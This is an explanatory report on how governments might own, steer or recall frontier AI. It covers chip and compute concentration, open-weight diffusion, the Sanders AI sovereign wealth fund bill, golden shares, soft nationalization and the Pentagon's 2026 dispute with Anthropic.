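# Public control of frontier AI and the difficulty of regaining control over a technology that has spread

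## What public control of AI means and what the spread of the technology changes

Public control of frontier AI is the ability of a public, usually acting through its government, to own, direct or restrain the development of the most capable AI systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. In late 2026, nearly all frontier models come from private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Proposals for public control range from buying shares in these companies to cutting off the supply of chips. All of these proposals face the difficulty that a finished model is a computer file, and people around the world already hold copies of some very capable ones.

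### From chips to users

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, and only specialized processors perform them fast enough. The US company Nvidia sells most of these processors but depends on a few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated the market is at each step of the AI supply chain, using the index that US competition authorities apply to mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000 and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. The authorities regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The market for machines that print the finest circuits scores 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, scores 8,100, and the Taiwanese manufacturer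 TSMC does about 90 percent of it. Three firms make the fast memory, which scores 4,174. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150, though this last figure is based on traffic through a single platform.

These numbers matter because a government needs a control point, a stage in making or using a technology that involves few enough actors or objects for the government to act on them. Chip production is a better control point than the market for models, but most governments have no authority over factories in Taiwan or the Netherlands. Akimitsu argues that this is why states fight over these steps with export controls and industrial policy instead of competition law. Model development is also concentrated when counted by country instead of by firm. American and Chinese organizations released about nine in ten of the frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025,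 so the two governments could reach most developers if they acted together, but neither could alone.

The chips go into data centers. The research institute Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large sites in operation or under construction in July 2026, and only three of the top 60 were in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone held roughly a quarter. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), whose estimates leave out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

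OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Some of those cloud companies, such as Google, also compete with them. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, traced the ties among about 9,700 organizations from more than 13,000 public documents. They describe a network with loops, in which one company may sell chips or cloud capacity, train models and invest in its own customers. They caution that public documents omit private deals. A regulator that relies on published information will therefore miss some of the dependencies it would like to use.

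Training turns this computing power into a model. A model starts as a very long list of numbers with no useful pattern. The developer repeatedly feeds it text, code and images, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic tests rate as good. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can copy and run the model. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, is the usual measure of the size of a model project. It leaves out experiments, which Epoch AI estimates used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so a rule that applied only to final training runs would miss much of the research.

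Release comes last. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and users send requests to its service over the internet, so the company can monitor the traffic, refuse a customer or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. By late November 2026 Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world by number of parameters, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Releasing the weights alone does not meet the standard definition of open source, which also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covered sixteen notable open releases, none of which included such an account. People who download such a model can run and alter it, but could not rebuild it from scratch.

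Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and users, can happen through downloading or distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model and acquires some of its abilities without having its weights. Keeping a model closed therefore does not fully prevent its abilities from spreading. In September 2026, the four strongest models in the ranking that Mozilla used were closed and the next four were open. The lag between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it was about four months.

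### Three aims

People who call for public control of AI want at least three different things but often describe them in the same words.

One aim of public control is to capture value, so that the public receives income from AI companies or owns part of them. Hajdari reports in *Public ownership of AI?* that Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and President Trump have all spoken in favor of some public stake but disagree about its size. The usual way to do this is through a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that holds shares and spends or pays out the returns. Such a fund can collect dividends for decades without changing any of the companies' models.

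Another is to influence which models companies build, when they release them and to whom. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides this into custody of the systems, authority over release, control of access and the final right to decide. Nationalization, the transfer of a private company into state ownership and control, would give the state all four at once. A state can also gain some of each through contracts, reviews and restrictions while the company stays private, which people call soft nationalization.

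The remaining aim is to recall a model that is already in use. This can work with a closed model because users have only a connection to it, which the company can cut. It worked in June 2026, when the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model.

A measure may serve more than one aim. A fund with half of a company's voting shares could collect income and also overrule the management, while a fund with 5 percent of the shares and no votes could only collect income. Much of the disagreement about public stakes comes from people having different kinds of fund in mind.

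### One company, two models

Meta's releases of October 2026 show that diffusion affects the three aims differently. On October 12, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, which are available through its own service. Three days later, the company published the weights of a different model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), this model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

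If a government wanted to regain control of Muse Spark Open, it could order Meta and the other companies that offer the download (Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft) to take down the files. New copies would become harder to find, but existing ones would keep working, even if the government nationalized Meta. They run without a connection to Meta and send no signal to show where they are. Their holders can also retrain them, so the extra safety training that Meta gave the model may not last.

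Suppose that Meta is training a successor to Muse Wonder, as the talk of a ladder suggests. Its weights would sit in data centers that Meta owns or rents, and barring theft nobody else would have a copy. A government could inspect the model, delay it, attach conditions or forbid the release of its weights. The earlier release does not bind anyone here. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, so the company itself treats each release as a fresh decision. Meta's hardware is also much easier to find than the hardware needed to run the released model. Two desktop computers can run that model, whereas Meta's AI laboratory was using the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate for its research, training and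 services together.

The public could also still get a share of Meta's profits by buying a stake in the company or taxing it. The spread of the technology therefore makes recall impossible, while the other two aims remain possible but harder to achieve.

The spread of open models makes it harder to capture the value of AI through prices. Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60 percent of the price. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026), in *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道*, argued that strong open models cut the profits that closed laboratories can put into their next models and lower the companies' valuations. Both effects would hurt a public fund invested mainly in laboratory shares. Some of the income may move to whoever has the chips to run open models. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explained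 that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, and that its plan to release the weights would let other organizations host the model. If the income does move this way, a public that owned data centers might capture more of it than one that owned a laboratory.

A government can steer only the companies under its authority. Washington can delay Meta's next model but not Moonshot's. The Cairo Review points out that each new power over American releases also makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear an interruption. The time available for steering varies by company, because the chance to steer a model ends on the day the company opens it. xAI has opened older versions of its Grok model while keeping the newest closed, whereas Alibaba opened a flagship model for the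 first time in August 2026.

### The other meaning of capture

Capturing AI for the public is easy to confuse with regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that as a rule regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The risk of regulatory capture grows where technology changes fast, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI.

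*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out that companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. An agency that needs expert advice on frontier models, for example, will find that most of the experts work for the companies it regulates. The paper also concedes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

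The risk depends on the means of control. A safety test that only rich companies can afford to pass shields them from competition. Public shareholdings in AI companies create a conflict within the government, because a treasury that relies on AI dividends loses money whenever a regulator holds back a model. A state that succeeds in capturing value from AI could therefore become less willing to steer the technology.

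### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a regulator free of capture has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, a government could still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his shorter version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control gets harder because people and institutions arrange their affairs around the technology and groups that profit from it resist any change.

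AI differs from this pattern in two ways, one discouraging and one hopeful. Collingridge wrote of control that becomes expensive, which a rich and determined state can still pay for, but no state can find every copy of a file, however much it spends. More hopefully, AI models come in generations. The government gains experience with one model before the next is finished, so it learns something while it can still make decisions. How much this helps depends on how closely the next model resembles the last.

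Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. Society should keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate error and watch for signs that one of them is becoming entrenched. He favored many small units over a few huge ones with specialized and expensive infrastructure, because small units are easier to change. If many developers each supply AI models, society doesn't depend on any single model, but a government has few points at which it can exert control. His advice on ignorance is easier to apply to AI. When people lack knowledge about a new technology, they can learn something from decisions about similar ones, and the obvious candidates here are nuclear technology, biotechnology and the internet.

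A government that acts early will lean toward nonproliferation, a policy of limiting who has a dangerous capability. If it acts late, it has to rely more on adaptation, which reduces the harm the capability does once it has spread.

### The proposed means of control

The proposals differ greatly in ambition. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a light-touch approach, a US national project to build advanced AI first, a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's work, and an international halt. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course, and they favor building the capacity for a halt. Others want the state to compete instead of imposing bans. They propose public AI, which means publicly funded models and computing capacity that the public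 may use, under institutions accountable to it. Pre-release approval lies between these positions and lets a government decide whether, when or to whom a company may release a new model. Some of these measures can withdraw a closed model from use, but none can recall open weights.

| Means of control | Control point | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Public shares or a public wealth fund | Ownership of the companies | Capturing value; steering only with enough votes |
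| Nationalization or a national project | The laboratory, its staff, weights and computing capacity | Steering; capturing value; recall of closed models |
| Soft nationalization | Government contracts, security reviews, access to models | Steering |
| Public AI | Publicly funded computing capacity and research staff | Steering the public's own models; capturing value as cheap access |
| Pre-release approval | The decision to release | Steering; recall of closed models if the power extends past release |
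| National chip and data center controls | Chip factories, exports, large data centers | Steering, by limiting who can train |
| International halt | The same hardware, under a treaty | Steering, by stopping new frontier models |

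## Public ownership of shares in AI companies

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to put a 50 percent stake in every large American AI company into a public wealth fund. OpenAI and President Trump have discussed smaller stakes that companies would give voluntarily. How much control the public gained along with the income would depend on the shares' voting rights and who exercised them.

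### How the Sanders bill works

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The test uses receipts, so a company that loses money would still owe the tax. It counts receipts from AI data centers, the chips and other hardware that go into them, advanced robotics, and the development, distribution or sale of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia would owe the tax along with OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill applies to "activities related to" these fields, which might include building a data center.

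A company would pay the state in newly issued shares. A company with *N* shares must issue *N·s*/(1 − *s*) new ones to give the state a fraction *s* of the company. A 50 percent stake requires 100 new shares for every 100 existing ones, and a 5 percent stake requires about 5.3. Current owners would keep all their shares, but under the Sanders bill each share would represent half as much of the company as before. The state would receive every class of share in proportion, so a founder whose special shares carry 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30 percent.

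Whenever the company issued more shares, to investors or employees, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund. This rule protects the fund from dilution, but it makes raising money expensive. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half-owned by the fund, sells $10 billion of new shares, and the cash raises its value to $110 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion of that and the fund, with its free matching shares, holds $55 billion. The original private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. Every dollar raised this way costs them fifty cents, so AI companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

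Google, Amazon and Microsoft do much besides AI, so the bill would make them split off their AI businesses and give the fund shares only in those. The separated company could not finance any other kind of business or share a director with one, and a company in another line of business could not hold it. On a literal reading, the part of Microsoft that sells office software could not keep a stake in OpenAI. Companies would have 90 days to finish, which is very little time to divide a company like Google, whose search engine and AI models share data centers and engineers. The bill is also unclear about when the tax would apply, because one clause postpones it until the split is complete and the next imposes it at the deadline even if the split is late.

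A new body within the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate its seven members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after leaving. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the lists of candidates from which the president would choose as bipartisan. But under the bill, the Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists and the speaker of the House the other three. The opposition would have a right to be consulted on five of the seats, and no party could hold more than four. Had the bill passed in the summer of 2026, President Trump would have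 chosen the commissioners from lists written by Republican leaders.

The commission would use its shares to elect as many directors as it could to each company's board. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if doing so reduced the company's profits. Directors normally owe a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who can sue them for breaching it, but the bill would bar such suits. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique by the center-right think tank American Action Forum, notes that this immunity would also cover private directors who voted with the government's directors.

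### Where the plan came from

Before Sanders took up the idea, the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed in *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025) that companies developing generative AI should pay a one-time tax in shares. They argued that the companies had trained their models on the public's writing, images and conversations without permission, and that workers who lose their jobs to AI should share in its profits. They preferred shares to cash partly because young technology companies often report losses for years, so an income tax collects little from them until they dominate their market. A tax in shares also reaches foreign investors. The United States may be unable to tax a Saudi state fund directly, but issuing new shares to pay the tax reduces that fund's stake in the company along with every other shareholder's.

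The bill goes much further than the article. Bearer-Friend and Polcz made the tax a one-time charge because an annual one would eventually give the state a controlling interest, which they did not want. They left the rate to the political process. They also considered giving the shares directly to households, which would make the benefit easy to see. But they expected this to waste most of the shares' influence, since small shareholders seldom take part in running a company and each would have a tiny vote.

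The tax faces a constitutional challenge whatever its rate. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who considers the bill a plain violation of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Somin thinks that calling the seizure a tax changes nothing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had expected a lawsuit on these grounds. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they answer with a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the beds of the Chesapeake Bay. The decision shows that a tax need not be in cash, but the court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, which half the votes in a company are not.

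Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. But in August, *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) reported that the general idea of public co-ownership of AI had won bipartisan support. The two parties agree only on the principle, because the Republican version differs from Polcz and Bearer-Friend's on nearly every point that matters for control.

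### Voluntary stakes

The idea that AI companies might promise to share their gains predates the bill by several years. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, under which a company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an extraordinary level, but would not give up any shares or votes. Signing would be cheap because the company would owe nothing unless it became richer than almost any company in history.

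OpenAI revived the idea in April 2026 with a policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Sam Altman had first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that he liked the idea of making the public a partner in the AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared his remark with Sanders's plan. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Altman had in mind a stake of 5 percent in each leading company, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

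Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks very preliminary and mentioned putting the shares into Trump accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, as one possible route. Much like the direct distribution that Bearer-Friend and Polcz rejected, this would give households income but almost no influence over the companies. As far as public reporting shows, no AI developer has yet handed over shares under either the Trump or the Sanders plan.

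OpenAI's offer aroused suspicion because it became public six days after the company had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the state as a shareholder to protect them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call a voluntary deal a bribe to stall regulation. They expect that the government would get non-voting shares or a right to some revenue, which a later administration could trade away in private. Huddleston and DeHaven, who oppose public stakes of every kind, doubt that such a deal would be voluntary, because a company that needs federal contracts, antitrust clearance and permits for its data centers can't easily refuse the government.

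The nearest precedent is the US government's stake in Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government converted grants that Intel was due under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support domestic chip production, into a 9.9 percent stake at $20.47 a share. The government became Intel's largest shareholder, and its stake has since grown to be worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Intel announced at the time that the government would have no seat on its board and would, with limited exceptions, vote as the board recommended. Formally, then, the public's largest holding in a technology company brings it income but hardly any control. The administration can influence Intel in other ways, but it could already do so before it owned shares.

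### What a fund could pay

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, which implies that the taxed businesses are together worth about $14 trillion. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each of the 340 million people in the United States. The bill also names health care, education, housing and a healthy environment as uses for the money, and spending on those would reduce the $1,000.

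The table applies the same 5 percent payout to smaller stakes in the same companies. It assumes that the tax would not change the companies' total value, which is optimistic if investors expect the state to be a bad owner.

| Public stake | New shares per 100 existing | Value of stake | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2.0 | $280 billion | $14 billion | about $40 |
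| 5 percent | 5.3 | $700 billion | $35 billion | about $100 |
| 10 percent | 11.1 | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | about $200 |
| 50 percent | 100 | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,000 |

A fund that owns shares in AI companies may have no cash to spend, because these companies do not typically pay dividends. This is the first objection in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026), written by a University of Michigan tax scholar who is broadly sympathetic to the plan. To raise money, the fund would have to sell shares, and it might eventually have none left. It could press the companies to start paying dividends, but those go to all shareholders. For a fund with half the shares to receive $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion.

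Under the bill, no payout shall "require the sale" of the fund's shares, but the commission is not forbidden to sell them. The matching rule would not replace the sold shares, because it applies only when a company issues new ones. If the fund sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its half of the companies would shrink to about 30 percent in ten years (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰). If the companies also issued new shares worth 2 percent of the total each year, the fund's matching shares would slow the decline slightly and leave it with about a third.

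The fund's payouts could last much longer than its voting power. If share prices rose by at least 5.3 percent a year, the remaining shares would be worth as much as the holding was before, and the checks would not shrink. Bearer-Friend and Polcz now argue that a fund starting with half of each company could sell shares regularly without weakening its influence. This may be true for a few years, since an owner of 40 percent is still powerful. But it is hard to reconcile with their original article, which proposed that the fund keep its shares and borrow against them. Borrowing would preserve the fund's votes, but if share prices stayed flat, ten years of such payouts would leave it with debts equal to half the value of its holding, before interest.

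Sanders's office also maintains that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares. But if their price fell by half, the yearly check would too, and families who had come to count on $1,000 would get $500. If the fund had borrowed, it would still owe the whole debt. The bill forbids the commission to spend the fund's money on rescuing a failing AI company, but Congress could still use other money, and it would be under pressure to do so because every voter would be a part owner.

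Supporters often point to the public funds of Alaska and Norway. A summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the Alaska Permanent Fund at more than $89 billion. Alaska has paid a yearly dividend for decades, but the amount was $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, so even an established fund's payments can vary widely. Both funds invested their oil income broadly. Norway's invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, and may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any one. The Sanders fund would begin with half of a single industry and would lose heavily if competition from open-weight models drove down that industry's profits. To follow Norway's approach, it would have to sell most of its AI shares early and buy shares in other industries, which would give up the influence the bill is meant to secure.

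### What the votes could control

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders but could not pass one alone. It would need the support of one private shareholder, or of one private director in a board vote, and the immunity clause would make that support easier to get. This is considerable power, because a board can dismiss a chief executive, refuse to fund a training run or keep a new model's weights closed. Board members can also learn of a dangerous project before any regulator does, which is one reason Bearer-Friend and Polcz favor ownership in addition to regulation. A fund with a 5 percent stake in ordinary shares would usually be outvoted.

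Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but his bill would make that difficult. The commission would own half of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business, which compete with one another. To protect that competition, the bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in any way that coordinates the companies' competitive conduct, or has that effect. A model's release date is surely part of that conduct. A slowdown is likely to last only if the fund's directors delay risky models at all the companies at once, because a company that delayed alone would lose customers to its rivals. But delaying them all would probably violate the ban on coordination.

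The American Action Forum fears the opposite, that the fund's directors would coordinate despite the bill's ban. They would all have the same five goals and would naturally vote alike, and the forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. It cites the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that forbids one person to serve as a director of two competing companies. The forum goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal, because index funds routinely hold shares in competing companies, though they seldom put their own people on the boards. The bill makes no exception for safety, and a ban loose enough to permit a joint safety delay would also permit much of the collusion the forum fears.

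### The state as owner and regulator

Huddleston and DeHaven share the concern that a government with shares in AI companies would hesitate to regulate them, and add that it might favor those companies when making purchases. Two former officials who ran the CHIPS program made the same complaint about Intel. Avi-Yonah quotes them asking whether policymakers would set chip strategy "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders".

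The conflict grows with the public's stake. Suppose a regulator held back several new models for safety reasons and the companies lost a tenth of their value. If the public owned half the shares, it would lose about $35 billion a year in payouts, or $100 a person. Few safety rules have had so visible a cost for every voter. If the public owned 5 percent, the loss would be about $10 a person, and hardly anyone would notice. However, Avi-Yonah expects voters to blame the government for harm done by companies it partly owns, which might make the government more careful or put politicians off public ownership altogether.

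Defenders reply that a tax set by law is more transparent and impartial than the deals the administration already makes. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. Every company above the threshold would pay the same rate, so the government would have less reason to favor one over another than it does now, when it owns part of Intel and none of Intel's rivals. That is a fair answer to the charge that the government would pick winners among the large companies, but it does not help a new company still below the threshold, whose success would lower the value of the public's shares.

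Huddleston and DeHaven also worry about speech. A government with half the votes could press a company to change how its chatbot answers questions about the government, or to hand over what users have typed. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to alter its product. The Pentagon did that without owning any shares, but a seat on the board would let officials apply the same pressure with less publicity.

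### Golden shares

A golden share lets its holder veto certain company decisions, however small a stake it represents. Britain kept golden shares in some of the utilities it privatized, and the US government received one in 2025 as a condition of the sale of U.S. Steel to Japan's Nippon Steel. Avi-Yonah sees the power to regulate as the main attraction of public ownership and faults Bearer-Friend and Polcz for leaving out the golden share.

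For steering AI, a golden share, which lets the government veto specified decisions, has clear advantages over a large block of ordinary shares. The government could name the decisions that matter, such as the release of a model's weights, the sale of the company or the transfer of its computing capacity abroad. It would also keep its veto, whereas a fund's influence would shrink as it sold shares to pay for dividends. A golden share need not bring any income, so the government would lose no money by using it, but a public that wanted a share of the profits would still have to tax the companies or hold ordinary stock. A veto can also only block what a company proposes, such as a release. It cannot make the company carry out safety research or build a model for a purpose the public cares about.

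Avi-Yonah doubts that even a golden share would be enough if AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect. He suggests treating the largest AI companies as public utilities, with state supervision of their prices and services, as American governments once treated railroads and electricity suppliers. This would give the government continuing authority over how the companies operate without having to own them.

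## Nationalizing AI laboratories or directing them as national projects

A government can direct an AI company in several ways without owning it, and the United States already uses some of these forms of soft nationalization. An outright takeover would give the state control of the whole laboratory, but the state would also have to pay the owners and run the laboratory itself.

### From contract terms to ownership

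A government that buys AI services can write conditions into the contract, such as where the model runs and what it may do, but these cover only the government's own use. Reporting and security rules go further by regulating how the company itself operates. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supplies, to make developers of powerful models disclose their safety tests and large computing clusters. A state can also require laboratories to vet their staff and guard their models' weights. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, so poor security can undo every other form of control.

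The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will move in stages from gathering information to approving training runs and releases, and then to directing part of the work. It describes a takeover as likely only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

| Step | What the government does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Buys services on conditions | A say over its own use of the model |
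| Reporting and security rules | Demands test results, staff vetting and protection of weights | Knowledge of what the laboratory is building; less risk of theft |
| Conditional permission | Reviews training runs or releases | Power to delay or block a model |
| Direction of research | Funds classified projects; steers chips and electricity to chosen work | Models built for its own purposes |
| Ownership | Buys or takes the company | Choice of managers, custody of the weights, profits and losses |

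Until the last step, the managers can refuse a contract, delay or go to court. The government may also achieve its aims through the companies that rent computing capacity to the laboratories. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted US officials to the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 that led to the temporary restriction in June 2026, and The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers could become a kind of regulator.

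China's government has less need to own its laboratories because it can register models, allocate computing capacity, place orders through state companies and give instructions through party channels. The Cairo Review calls this state steering and suggests that Beijing would seize a company only if the company became indispensable and refused guidance. It lists four developments that could make a takeover by the US government more likely: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learned of too late, military dependence on private models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

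### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to dictate terms to Anthropic, a laboratory it did not own. US defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used the model and had no technical means to enforce the policy.

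In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded a clause permitting all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

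Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. The district court pointed this out on August 27, when it ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic so broadly.

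The Pentagon had also issued the label under a second law, and Anthropic had to challenge that action in a different court, where it lost by two votes to one on September 25. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

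The Pentagon's defenders say that the military cannot rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. The government weakened the argument by conceding that Anthropic could not switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, raised another concern, that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every large language model, and in the California case the government accepted that Anthropic's was no riskier than the others.

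The pressure put Anthropic at risk of losing contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but the court record does not show that it gave up either restriction. In August the government was still discussing the use of Mythos, Anthropic's newer and more capable model, in sensitive work. The threat of lost business gives a state less leverage over a laboratory when the state needs what the laboratory makes.

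### Legal routes to control

The simplest way for the government to acquire a company is to buy it, which requires willing sellers and money from Congress. If the owners refuse, the government can use eminent domain, its power to take private property. The Fifth Amendment requires that the taking serve a public use and that the government pay just compensation, which courts normally measure by market value. The president also needs authority from Congress to take a company. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because no law had authorized it.

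The Defense Production Act does not let the government avoid these requirements. It originally let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Its main remaining power lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other business. The government can use it to get scarce computing capacity or a model sooner, but not to run the company.

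Whether the law could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions is uncertain. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded that the answer depends on what the government demands and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. An order to supply the existing model on new contract terms would be more like an ordinary purchase than an order to retrain the model without its safeguards would be, because the retrained model would be a product that the company does not make. No court has settled the question, because the administration apparently dropped the threat in favor of the supply chain label.

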